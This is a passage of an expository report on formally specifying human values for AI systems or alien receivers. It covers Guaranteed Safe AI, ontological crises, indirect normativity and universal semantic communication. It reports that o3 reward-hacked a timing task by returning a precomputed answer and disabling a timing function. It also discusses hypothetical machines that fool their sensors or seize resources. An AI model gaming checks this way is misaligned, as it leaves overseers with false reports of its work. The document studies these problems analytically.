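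□( Pain(b) → ◇¬Pain(b) )

which requires that whenever b is in pain, the pain eventually ends. It would allow the pain to last forty years, so a programmer would add a time limit. It would also allow the robot to kill b. To prevent that, one might write

□( Pain(b) → ( Alive(b) U ¬Pain(b) ) )

so that b has to stay alive until the pain is over. But the pain is over at the moment of death, so a robot that killed b would still satisfy the formula. The last part has to be "alive and not in pain", and even that permits killing b a moment later. Each of these errors is easy to fix once someone has noticed it.

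A formula can work as a requirement without the symbol O, for "it ought to be the case that", if a programmer builds a machine that rejects any plan that breaks the formula. It is a requirement because of how the machine uses it, and an alien could not learn that use from the formula alone.

Other additions allow for uncertainty, for example by requiring that pain end within an hour with a probability of at least 99 percent. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that specifications can also refer to what would have happened otherwise, which reward functions typically can't do. A rule could limit how much the machine raises the chance of an injury compared with doing nothing. They also want specifications that can be satisfied completely, so that the machine has no reason to keep pushing for more.

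### Satisfying the letter of a goal

AI systems often meet a specification in ways its authors did not intend, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model did this in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. In one task, METR wanted o3 to write a faster program for a calculation, but the formal goal was a high score from software that timed the program. The program o3 wrote searched the running software for the answer it had already computed and returned that answer. It also disabled a function that the software needed for accurate timing, and o3 achieved a high score without speeding up the calculation.

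In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that a trusted proof checker is much harder to "reward hack" than tests, because a program has to be correct in all cases and not just in the ones that someone thought to test. Requiring a proof therefore rules out programs that pass the tests but violate the specification, though the specification may still fail to capture its purpose. For example, a robot that kills its patients can satisfy the second formula above, and a proof checker would accept a valid proof that it does.

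### Diamonds in a new physics

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how someone would write a program that makes as much diamond as possible, even if it had unlimited computing power. This problem leaves out ethics, and diamond is much easier to define than pain, because it consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the machine's world model were a list of atoms with their positions and elements, a programmer could write a function that counted the atoms in diamond.

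But a machine that was good at making diamond would have to learn about the world, and might replace its world model with a better one. If the new model described protons, neutrons and electrons but had no entry for "carbon", the function would count no diamond, whatever the machine did. A programmer who anticipated this could define carbon as an atom with six protons, but that would work only until the machine adopted a model based on quantum fields, in which particles are not basic.

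*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) rejects defining the goal by what the machine perceives, even though the machine's cameras stay the same when its model of physics changes. The paper argues that a signal is only a proxy for the changes the builders want, and that the machine may manipulate it. For example, a diamond maximizer could put a photograph of diamonds in front of its camera.

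### A corridor with one square too many

De Blanc says an agent faces an "ontological crisis" when its goal refers to things that its new world model does not contain. He proposed a method for translating the goal and tested it on an agent in a corridor. The agent's initial model of the corridor has four squares. The agent can step left or right, and it can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the fourth square has a value of 1 and the others 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

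The method looks for a map φ (phi) from the new model to the old one, so that the agent can value each new square by looking up the old square it corresponds to. A second map, φ⁻¹, goes the other way. Good maps should let each model stand in for the other, which the agent can check as follows:

1. Start with a square in the new model and use φ to find the matching square in the old one.
2. Predict in the old model what happens after a step to the left or right.
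3. Use φ⁻¹ to translate the result back.

The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. If T₀ and T₁ stand for the effects of an action in the old and new models, this means that T₁ ≈ φ⁻¹T₀φ. The same test runs in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will see. De Blanc measured how far the predictions differed, and had a program adjust both maps to make the total difference as small as it could. The best result in ten runs was this:

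| New square | Matching old square | Value to the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a chance of about one half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The answer is less obvious for other goals. If the agent's goal had been to stand on the second square, the map would give the new second square a value of 1 and the new third square about 0.5, even though nobody decided that the third square was half as good.

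De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also depends on the agent keeping the same sensors and actions, which are anchors in this report's terms. Without a way to match "left" in one model with "left" in the other, a mirror-image map would fit equally well and would send the agent to the wrong end. A sender and an alien receiver do not share sensors or limbs, so the method could not carry a goal between them without some other anchor.

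### Carrying "relieve pain" into a better model

A machine that keeps its sensors can still lose the point of a goal. Suppose a hospital machine has a microphone and can either wait or give a drug that paralyzes the patient. In its first world model, a patient is either in pain or not, and patients in pain cry. The drug seems to end pain, because the crying stops. The machine's goal gives a value of 1 to "no pain" and 0 to "pain". Later it learns a better model with three states:

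| State in the new model | What the microphone picks up | What the drug does | Matching old state | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| comfortable | quiet | no change | no pain | 1 |
| in pain and crying | crying | makes the patient silent but still in pain | pain | 0 |
| in pain and silent | quiet | no change | no pain | 1 |

Jeffrey Lawson, who was paralyzed during surgery, was in silent pain. De Blanc's criterion matches this state with "no pain", because that is the only state in the old model in which the microphone is quiet. The machine would therefore paralyze a crying patient and count this as success, even though its new model distinguishes silent pain from comfort.

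The method has translated the old goal accurately, including its mistake. The hospital would want silent pain to count as pain, but the machine cannot infer this from the old goal or the two models. A programmer could inspect the new model and add the correction by hand. If the machine learned that model by itself, the programmer would have to find the right state without the help of a label such as "in pain and silent".

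People also have to revise their values when their picture of the world changes, and de Blanc suggests studying how they do it. The specialists who revised the definition of pain in 2020 had felt pain themselves and could draw on that experience.

### Wolfram's language for everyday matters

Some people think formal specification is the right approach despite these difficulties. Stephen Wolfram created the Wolfram Language, a programming language with built-in data about things like cities, chemicals and foods. In a 2016 essay on computational law, he proposed extending it into a "symbolic discourse language" that could express what people say in ordinary conversation. People could then use it to write contracts, laws and principles for AI systems. His main reason is that natural language is vague, whereas a computer could run a contract written in symbols and work out what follows from it.

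Wolfram places himself in the tradition of Leibniz and Wilkins, but he does not expect anyone to find a perfect set of principles. He argues that even very simple programs can behave in ways nobody can predict without running them. He concludes that any set of rules will have consequences its writers did not foresee, so they would have to keep amending it.

His language has an advantage over Wilkins's tables because a symbol for a chemical gives a computer access to data and formulas it can calculate with. The language would help people who already know what pain is to say exactly what they want done about it. Without the databases behind the symbols, an alien would be no better off than a reader of Wilkins without his tables. Those databases contain much of what humans have recorded about the world, so supplying them would give the alien far more than a formal language.

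### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most developed proposal comes from Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They want AI systems to come with a mathematical guarantee of safety built from three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least proves an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

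"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that testing alone cannot guarantee that an AI is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers had a better theory. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so people need to trust only a small checking program, not the AI that wrote the proof.

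A safety guarantee is only as reliable as the world model it is based on. If the model has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for 1,000 steps is guaranteed only about a 37 percent chance of being safe in reality (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that theirs makes them explicit.

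Dalrymple led a program based on these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the program's budget at £59 million. The agency has since narrowed the program, dropping its plan to train specialized AI systems and moving £18 million into tools for formal modeling and proof. It also canceled a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the first application. Nora Ammann, who now directs the program, explains in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI had advanced faster than expected and that an international agreement to use powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had become less likely. The program is due to end in late 2027, and Dalrymple now advises it.

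Formal proof suits software security because, as in mathematics, much of what people want from software concerns the software itself. Engineers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification, and it withstood sustained attacks by testers in systems that included a crewed helicopter. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple says the aim is to keep an untrusted AI in a secure container and release only the programs it has proved correct, rather than to prove the AI itself safe. He estimates such methods could eventually cover tasks worth 5 to 12 percent of GDP. For AI's values more generally, he now puts his hopes in training, because he thinks models learn something about goodness from human writing.

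### Who writes "harm" into the specification

A verifier can prove that a machine will never cause harm only if someone has first defined harm. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Whether a chatbot's advice turns out to be harmful may depend on countless facts about the person who follows it, so a specification that forbids harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. And if the specification uses something easier to measure that usually goes along with harm, a capable system may find situations in which harm occurs without it.

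Their first reply is that many useful specifications do not have to mention harm. A DNA synthesizer could come with a proof that it will never produce certain pathogens. Its specification needs only a list of genetic sequences, which a formal language can express perfectly. This is a good answer for such machines, and it might prevent much of the danger from a powerful technology. But people had to choose the sequences, and the list does not include the reasons those sequences are bad.

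For broader uses, the paper points to existing work on defining harm formally. Joseph Halpern, one of its authors, developed such a definition with Sander Beckers and Hana Chockler. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for them than some default, when a different action would have avoided this. The definition deals carefully with cause and effect, but it assumes that someone has already assigned a number to how good each outcome is for the person. To apply it to Isabel Jordan, someone would first have to supply a number that reflected a pain no doctor could detect.

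A specification could also combine top-level logic with neural networks that have learned to recognize concepts such as pain. Dalrymple and colleagues place this approach at level 4 on a scale from 0, for no specification, to 7, for one that encodes everything people might want in every situation. This approach seems more practical than writing out every definition by hand. But the network would learn what "pain" refers to from examples, so the formal language alone would not define the concept.

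They also reply that the difficulty is not unique to their proposal, because most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should aim for. That was a fair point about reward functions, but it applies less well to current chatbots, whose developers describe the desired behavior mostly in natural language, and sharing the difficulty doesn't remove it. More hopefully, they argue that AI can help people write specifications, for example by finding cases in which two drafts give different answers, so that a person can look at them and choose. Ammann expects this work to become more important because, as AI takes over the proving, people's trust will depend on the specifications. Her program is also studying how the people affected could agree on which risks are acceptable.

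All these replies leave some of the judgment to people. Dalrymple and colleagues mention in passing that a specification could do this openly, by defining harm in terms of how a group of wise humans would judge an outcome.

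## Defining values by a formal pointer to humans

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining harm by how wise humans would judge an outcome, which is a form of indirect specification. The sender describes a process, such as people thinking carefully, and defines the values as whatever that process would produce. A sender who wants pain relieved then has to give a mathematical definition of the people in the process rather than of pain, because those people already know what pain is.

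Nick Bostrom named this approach "indirect normativity". According to the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, it specifies an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Part of its appeal is that a direct list of values may be worthless if it is even slightly wrong. *Superintelligence 14*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, compares such a list to a phone number with one wrong digit, but notes that people disagree about whether values are that fragile.

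### Fred and the two boxes

The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed as the goal for a very powerful AI. He introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request, but he would have chosen box B if he had known. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve, believing that this protects other people. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred wants, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

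CEV applies this to everyone. It is what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky names three things that could go wrong when someone predicts this:

- *Spread* means that the result is unpredictable. Nobody may be able to tell whether a patient would, on reflection, accept a painful treatment.
- *Muddle* means that a person's wishes conflict. The patient might regret the treatment if she had it and regret refusing it if she didn't.
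- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. If the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should not guess, and the attempt should "fail visibly and safely".

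Yudkowsky did not provide a formula. He called the procedure that turns knowledge about Fred into Fred's volition "something complicated" and warned that naming it would not make it work. One could give the same name to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. He thought the task was hopeless to program by ordinary means and expected people to teach it to an intelligent AI. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that he considered the proposal obsolete almost at once, partly because he had confused how such an AI should start out with what would make a world nice to live in.

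### Christiano's construction

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to write the missing formula. He believed it was the first precise specification of a "not terrible" goal, meaning one that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

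In simplified form, with a volunteer called Mira, the construction has four steps:

1. Record a long series of things that Mira sees and hears, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and what she does after each, y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on.
2. Define H as the shortest program, in a stated programming language, that gives every recorded output when it receives the inputs up to that point.
3. Define a virtual room with a library, a terminal and a computer of unlimited speed, and let H live and think there for a very long time.
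4. Read what H finally types at the terminal as a utility function U, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome.

The machine's goal is to maximize U. U is well defined even if nobody carries out these steps, just as the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is a definite number although nobody has calculated it.

Defining values by a pointer to humans avoids several difficulties of defining them directly. If H behaves like Mira, it can draw on her memories of pain, notice that killing patients would end their pain, and rule out doing so. If the library also contains Isabel Jordan's account, H can decide what to do about pain that doctors cannot explain. The sender and receiver also don't have to agree on which ideas are simple, because the definition states which programming language to use for Kolmogorov complexity.

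### Whether the shortest program is Mira

Many programs fit the record. One behaves like Mira for the whole recorded year and then types only zeros. It is longer than a program that always behaves like Mira, because it has to include the date and the new rule, so the definition excludes it. A long record should also exclude most programs that are nearly right. A model of Mira's brain with a few thousand random errors would probably produce nonsense that wouldn't match the record.

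A program could still reproduce the whole record and lack a capacity that Mira had no occasion to use. If she was never bereaved during the year, a shorter program might fit her behavior without any capacity for grief. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls a similar difficulty the value generalization problem: people care about much more than they can demonstrate through their actions. The paper argues that human values have a rational structure, which would let an AI infer some of them from others. For example, if Mira wants to avoid pain and believes that a drug prevents it, she probably wants the drug. This should work well for values that follow from others, but less well for a basic value that left no trace in the record.

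The shortest program might also describe more than Mira. It could predict her behavior by simulating the laws of physics and reading off what happens at her desk. That program would contain her desk as well as Mira, and the record doesn't determine what it would do with inputs from an imaginary room. A sender could avoid this problem by sending an exact emulation of her brain instead, but nobody can make one yet.

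### Programs with inhabitants

Instead of choosing the single shortest program, a definition can use the weighted vote described earlier, in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. This weighting is called the universal prior. In 2016 Christiano argued that someone could manipulate it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some short programs compute whole universes, and intelligent beings evolve in some of these.
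2. Such beings could work out that people elsewhere make important decisions with the universal prior, and might want to influence those decisions.
3. They could calculate what records such people would have made, and write one of them out in a prominent place in their own universe.
4. The program "compute this universe and read that place" then fits the record, and after the record ends, the beings can write whatever they like.

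The beings do not have to exist anywhere, because the definition depends on what every program would output, including programs that would compute universes with inhabitants.

The outcome depends on which program is shorter. The honest program has to describe our universe and then pick out Mira. The rival program only has to describe the other universe and a prominent place in it, because the beings there narrow down the possible records themselves by choosing ones that matter to somebody. They would have to divide their efforts among many possible decisions, but a universe has far fewer important decisions than places where data could be read. If the rival program were ten bits shorter, it would have about a thousand times the weight, and H would type what the beings wanted.

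Nobody can calculate these lengths, so the argument doesn't establish that manipulation would happen, and its second step is especially speculative. But a very powerful machine's goal should not depend on which of two unknown programs is shorter. Penalizing programs that take a long time to run might help, since computing a universe until its inhabitants understand the universal prior would take an extremely long time. But the penalty would also favor quick, crude imitations of Mira over accurate ones.

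### A very long time in a room

Even a perfect copy of Mira might deliberate badly. She could become lonely or fall for a bad argument, and a typing error at the terminal could be disastrous. She could use the unlimited computer to simulate colleagues who check her work, but she could also build an AI on it that deceives her. The machine outside is another danger, because it would benefit if she chose a U that was easy to maximize. The definition can prevent the machine from influencing her directly by giving the room no input from outside, but she would expose herself to its influence again if she simulated it to find out what it would do with her answer.

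*Normative extrapolated volition*, a later account of Yudkowsky's idea, gives the example of someone who wants revenge on a rival family but could change their mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. A skilled speaker might also persuade a peaceful person to seek revenge. People who change their minds usually regard the change as progress. In *Superintelligence 23*, a discussion of CEV, one participant imagines a society that moves from morality A to morality B and another that moves from B to A, and expects both to believe they have improved. Another replies that a society can sometimes see that it has declined, for example if its members want to return to an arrangement that was better for everyone but can't coordinate to do so. The reply is correct about such cases, but it doesn't give Mira a general test for whether her thinking has gone wrong.

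Different people might also reach different conclusions. Suppose one person wants to remove the most total pain and another wants to relieve the worst pain first. Even if both know all the facts, more reflection might not change either view. *Superintelligence 23* quotes Olle Häggström's review of Bostrom's book, which raises a version of the common worry that human values cannot be made coherent. Under CEV, an AI would act only on what the two people agree about, such as relieving pain when nobody loses anything by it. One participant points out that incoherent values would be a problem for any plan for the future, not just for CEV.

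Christiano's construction produces an answer whether or not people agree, because it can start from one person. Mira might choose to consult others, or define U so that the machine would later ask people what they want. But she would also be free to ignore the pain of animals, or of anyone she disliked, so the result depends heavily on who is recorded.

### Changing a file in the past

Tamsin Leake proposed a different way to consult people in 2022, called the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. It does not define a person separately from the world. Instead it works with an event that really happens:

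1. A researcher saves a large file of random data, the "question", and some time later, perhaps a week, saves another file, the "answer".
2. A formula considers all programs that could compute a universe, with more weight for shorter ones, and identifies places where the question file occurs.
3. It divides such a universe into the question file and everything else, and puts a different file in the gap.
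4. It computes what would have happened next, and reads the new answer in the same way as the original one.

The substituted file can contain the question of what utility function the machine should maximize. In the altered history, the researcher opens the file, finds the question instead of noise, and spends the week working on it. If a week is too short, she can write notes and request another interval in which the file contains them. A chain of such weeks could provide centuries of thought without anyone aging or living in a virtual room.

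Finding the file is hard because a contrived enough rule can find any file almost anywhere. Suppose part of a universe contains the digits 1001 and the question is 1100. Reading the four digits in the order first, fourth, second, third gives 1100, although nobody wrote it there. Newman's theorem relies on the same freedom. But the formula can give less weight to longer rules. For a random file of a gigabyte, a rule that extracts it from unrelated matter must itself contain about a gigabyte of information, while a rule that reads it from the researcher's disk can be much shorter.

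The answer is harder to locate. A rule that finds the original answer at a particular place on a disk may fail in the altered history, because the researcher would have spent her week differently and might have saved the file elsewhere. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, Leake expects these rules to return "garbage" in the immense majority of other worlds, but hopes that the successful cases would agree with one another and outweigh the failures. That is plausible if the failures are random, but some would not be if beings in other universes can influence the result, as in Christiano's argument. That argument applies to QACI because it also gives shorter programs more weight.

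In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson wrote out the whole proposal as mathematics and believed they had filled in most of the critical details. They worked at Orthogonal, an organization devoted to formal goals. In *formal alignment*, Leake says the main reason for wanting such a goal is that whether maximizing it would turn out well has an objective answer, which in the limit does not depend on what maximizes it. This would be a great advantage with an alien receiver, because the sender knows nothing about its design.

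In an interstellar version, the sender would have to include the question file in the message, so the file would also exist on the receiver's planet. The formula would need a rule for choosing among the copies, such as taking the earliest.

### Reading values from a brain

Christiano and Leake define a process that asks people for their values, whereas June Ku wants a machine to work them out from people's brains. Her design in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. For each brain, the machine looks for the decision algorithm that has the same structure as the brain's causal processes and best compresses the brain's behavior. It then works out what the brain's beliefs and values are about, and combines the values of different people.

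Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, says nobody is sure how to determine what a system values from its physical or computational structure, and lists this among the philosophical problems of value learning. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann gave a precise reason for doubt in 2018. Suppose Tom takes an aspirin whenever his head hurts. He might dislike pain and choose well, or he might love pain and always make the worst possible choice. Both explanations predict the same behavior, and they are about equally short because adding a couple of minus signs turns one into the other. Ku's requirement that the algorithm match the brain's causal processes might help, because a brain that sought pain and failed would presumably work differently inside. Christiano and Leake largely avoid this difficulty, since Tom can type that he dislikes pain.

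Ku has also acknowledged a gap in how her design combines people's values. In *new metaethical ai summary and q and a at uc berkeley*, a questioner notes that it ranks outcomes without measuring how far apart they are. A ranking can place no pain above mild pain and mild pain above agony, but it doesn't settle whether a patient should choose certain mild pain or an operation with an even chance of no pain or agony. The questioner adds that treating two outcomes as the same, when everyone agrees that they are, can change the compromise between people. Ku replied that she would probably have to rank gambles as well as outcomes.

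Another question in *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* was what the speaker's design gains over Christiano's, which makes fewer assumptions about the nature of ethics. The questioner also suspected that people's moral views depend heavily on competition for status, and that many people might want to keep their present views from changing through further reflection. Christiano's construction would also have trouble if Mira wanted this.

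### Wentworth's pointers problem

Christiano's construction largely avoids the problem of reference until its last step. H is a mathematical object, so only its structure matters, as in arithmetic. A receiver that thought the recorded x's and y's described the weather would still define the same program and the same U. But in the last step U has to assign numbers to outcomes in the world, so the receiver needs to know which outcomes Mira's words are about.

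In 2020 Wentworth called the general difficulty the pointers problem. People's values concern things in their own models of the world, such as friends, trees and pains, rather than directly concerning atoms or sense impressions. A machine's better model may contain nothing that matches those things. Suppose a woman believes that her dead grandmother's spirit is in pain, and wants more than anything to relieve it. A receiver could understand her brain perfectly and still find no spirit to help. It could comfort her or perform the ritual she believes in, but neither is what she wants.

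The two models here belong to different minds from the start, unlike in de Blanc's ontological crises. Pain is probably a better case than the spirit, since something in the world does correspond to it. But a receiver's model might have no single entry for pain and instead contain tissue damage, several kinds of nerve activity and patterns of avoidance. Someone would have to decide which of these counted as pain.

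Mira might make that decision herself. With unlimited time, she could study physics and neuroscience until her world model was as good as the receiver's, then write U in that model's terms. She might also conclude that spirits do not exist, and ask what the woman would want if she knew that. This is a strong reply if physics has one best description that every advanced mind would recognize. But if the receiver's physics used very different concepts, Mira would have to write for a reader she knew nothing about, which was the sender's original problem.

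Mira could also judge the machine's actions instead of outcomes. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano considers replacing U(w), the value of a world w, with U′(a), how good people would judge an action a to be after idealized reflection. The machine then does not need a world model that matches Mira's, because her judgment of an action already takes its consequences into account. Christiano left open whether this substitute is satisfactory. The approach suits an AI whose builders know what form its actions take, such as strings of text. But to judge an alien's actions, Mira would have to know what its limbs do and what is happening around it.

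Wentworth's own hope is that natural abstractions will supply the match, but the experiments on neural networks did not test this for pain.

### Approximating a definition that nobody can compute

No program can find the shortest program for every record, and no real computer has the unlimited speed that Mira's room requires. Christiano expects a machine to reason about the construction's likely result instead of running it, much as a person can be fairly sure that Mira would not choose a future full of agony. A sufficiently intelligent machine might also realize what the definition describes and learn about it by watching people or asking them. In the meantime, it could take actions that would help under almost any U, such as keeping people alive and preserving its own options.

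Training such a machine would be difficult because learning systems improve by comparing their answers with correct ones, and nobody can compute even one value of U. Christiano thinks some minds must be able to pursue an abstractly defined goal to the best of their ability, because people can. A skeptic can reply that people judge abstract claims well only when the claims resemble ones that someone has checked, just as mathematicians' hunches rest on many proven theorems. Modern language models can predict what people would say after thinking carefully, but they learned this from human writing.

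A machine that took the definition too seriously could also do harm while working it out. It might seize enormous resources to improve its estimate of U. If it simulated Mira in enough detail, the simulation might feel pain, so a machine meant to relieve pain could cause it while learning its goal.

Nobody has built a machine that pursues any of these definitions. Christiano came to see such goals as at best a fallback in case methods with more direct human feedback failed. Ku has written her theory as a program, but its assumptions make it impossible to run on real brains. Leake's index of work on the proposal, *the QACI alignment plan*, still lists locating the files as a separate problem.

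### What the record contributes

An interstellar message could include Christiano's definition. The formula would be short, and a receiver that had learned a programming language from examples like McConnell's could read it. The record would make up nearly all of the message. At the Arecibo message's rate of about ten bits per second, a gigabyte would take some 25 years to transmit, and nobody knows whether a gigabyte would be enough to single out a person.

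Everything specific to human values is in that record. If the sender recorded a torturer instead, steps 2 to 4 would stay the same, and the result would be whatever utility function the torturer typed. If the record were a year of readings from a thermostat, H would be a very short program and would probably never type anything that a receiver could use as a goal. Mira's record is a string of digits, so it satisfies the rule that a message may contain only symbols, but nobody could derive it from axioms, so someone has to observe Mira and write down what she does.

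## What conversation and observation add

A receiver that had only Mira's record could not ask her anything, and nobody on Earth would find out if it had misunderstood her. If the receiver could instead converse with people or watch them going about their lives, it could test its guesses against their replies or behavior, even though they would still share no language.

### Getting help from a stranger

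In *Universal Semantic Communication I*, Juba and Sudan (2008) asked whether intelligent beings with no common language or background could communicate. They studied a weak computer that needs a powerful one to answer a hard yes-or-no question but doesn't know the powerful one's language. They proved that the weak computer can get the answer if the problem belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A powerful computer can prove the right answer to such a problem by responding to a series of unpredictable questions, so the weak computer can recognize a correct answer that it could not have found itself. They also proved that no such method exists for problems outside PSPACE.

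Juba and Sudan (2009), in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, proposed that two sides can communicate without a common language whenever their goals are "verifiable and compatible". Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) developed this into a general theory in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*. In one of their examples, a computer has to print a picture on a printer whose format it doesn't know. They call the computer the user and the printer the server, and an imaginary referee decides whether the user has achieved its goal. On this view, a message gets its meaning from what it accomplishes. They compare their model to Wittgenstein's example of a builder who calls out "slab!" and an assistant who brings one.

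The theory depends on two conditions:

- Helpfulness: the server would do the job for some user, though perhaps not for one that sends the messages this user sends.
- Sensing: the user can run a test that shows whether it is making progress. The test is safe if it always gives a warning, sooner or later, when there is no progress. It is viable if it gives no warnings once the user is communicating in a way that works.

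The main theorem concerns a whole class of servers that may all use different languages. Suppose that for each server there is a strategy that works, along with a safe test that gives no warnings while the user follows that strategy. Then one universal strategy works with every server in the class. Roughly, it goes like this:

1. List every possible strategy, meaning every program that could choose the user's next message from the messages so far.
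2. Follow the first strategy on the list and keep running its test.
3. If the test gives a warning, move on to the next strategy.

Because the tests are safe, the user eventually abandons any strategy that keeps failing. When it reaches one that works and has a viable test, it gets no more warnings, so it keeps that strategy.

This can take a very long time. If the right strategy is a program of 40 bits, the user may have to try about a trillion others first. At a thousand attempts per second, that could take 35 years, and a 60-bit program could take more than 36 million years. No method can avoid this exponential growth in general. For example, if a server ignores every message that doesn't begin with a randomly chosen secret password of ℓ bits, the chance that the user has found the password after m attempts is at most m/2^ℓ, whatever method the user follows.

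Goldreich and colleagues do not recommend using their method in practice. They advise trying the most likely strategies first, and a sender who begins with counting, as Freudenthal did, follows this advice. They also conjecture that much faster methods exist for some natural classes of servers. Interstellar distances would add long waits, since ten failures in a row with a receiver fifty light-years away would take a thousand years. The sender could avoid most of the waiting by sending a program to converse with the receiver at its location, but that program would have to run the test itself.

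A user that has a single task and must know when it is done needs a test that tells success from failure, which Goldreich and colleagues call sensing. They prove that no universal strategy exists for such a task without sensing. A user that lacks it can't know when to switch strategies or when to stop.

### Whether anyone can check that pain has stopped

Suppose Mira has a headache that an alien visitor could cure. She can feel whether her head still hurts, so by trying one signal after another, she might get the visitor to cure her before they had agreed on a single word. But she would be using the visitor as the computer uses the printer, reaching her goal without specifying a value. The visitor might learn only to give a certain injection when it hears a certain whistle, which would not lead it to help Tom with his headache.

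Someone else's pain is harder to check. If Mira tests whether a patient has stopped crying, the test is not safe in the theory's sense, because the hospital machine's paralyzing drug would also stop the crying. If the patients live on the visitor's planet, she has only the visitor's word that it has treated them.

The theory also assumes that the user can recover from its mistakes. A strategy counts as successful if it fails a finite number of times and works from then on. A helpful server must therefore still be able to help, whatever the earlier attempts did. This is reasonable for a printer, where a failed attempt wastes some paper, but a wrong attempt at treating pain could kill the patient.

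### A rabbit or its parts

A receiver that can watch people talk doesn't have to rely on blind trial and error. W. V. Quine considered how much such a receiver could learn in a thought experiment he called radical translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains the scenario, in which a linguist meets a man whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past and he says "Gavagai". She guesses this means "Lo, a rabbit". Once she has worked out his words for "yes" and "no", she can point at things and ask "Gavagai?" He says yes to a rabbit of a different color and no to an owl.

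A second linguist might translate the word as "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". The man's answers cannot show which linguist is right, because wherever there is a rabbit, there are also parts of one. Quine concluded that there was no fact about which translation is correct, not just that the linguists can't find out. Swapping Ada with the flint led to a similar difficulty for one-way messages, but here the linguist and the speaker can both see the rabbit.

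In practice, a linguist would write down "rabbit". According to Quine, quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), she follows an "implicit maxim" that short expressions probably refer to lasting, fairly uniform objects that move as a whole. Nothing the man did gave her evidence for this maxim. She brought it with her, and an alien linguist might have brought a different one.

Quine's ambiguity would rarely matter to someone who wanted help, since a visitor that fed every undetached rabbit part would also feed the rabbits. Translations do harm when they usually agree with the right one but sometimes don't, and questions can expose these. If the visitor asks "Pain?", Isabel Jordan will say yes although doctors can find no injury, and a patient with a numbed wound will say no. A one-way message could describe both cases, but the receiver might dismiss them as errors, whereas a visitor can ask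 again and ask other people. It can't ask an infant or an injured dog, so it would still have to decide what "pain" means for those who can't answer.

### Charity toward a speaker

Quine's student Donald Davidson noticed that an interpreter has to work out both what a speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes, because what the speaker says depends on both. If the man says "Gavagai" while looking at a brown hat, the word may cover hats, or he may have mistaken the hat for a rabbit. Davidson called what a speaker says a "vector of two forces", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*.

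Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons logically and believes roughly what she would believe in his place. Davidson thought this assumption was necessary, rather than kind, because someone whose remarks had no logical consistency would not be speaking a language, and there would be nothing to interpret. As she learns more, the interpreter can decide that the speaker is wrong about something if this makes better sense of him. Davidson accepted that several conflicting interpretations might still fit equally well.

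An interpreter can best imagine herself in someone's place if their senses are similar to hers. If an alien navigated by echoes, she would have to work out what it could perceive before guessing what it believed. McKenzie (2022), in *Investigating the foundations of meaning in a xenolanguage*, likewise holds that linguists studying an alien language would need assumptions to make up for being unable to look inside a mind.

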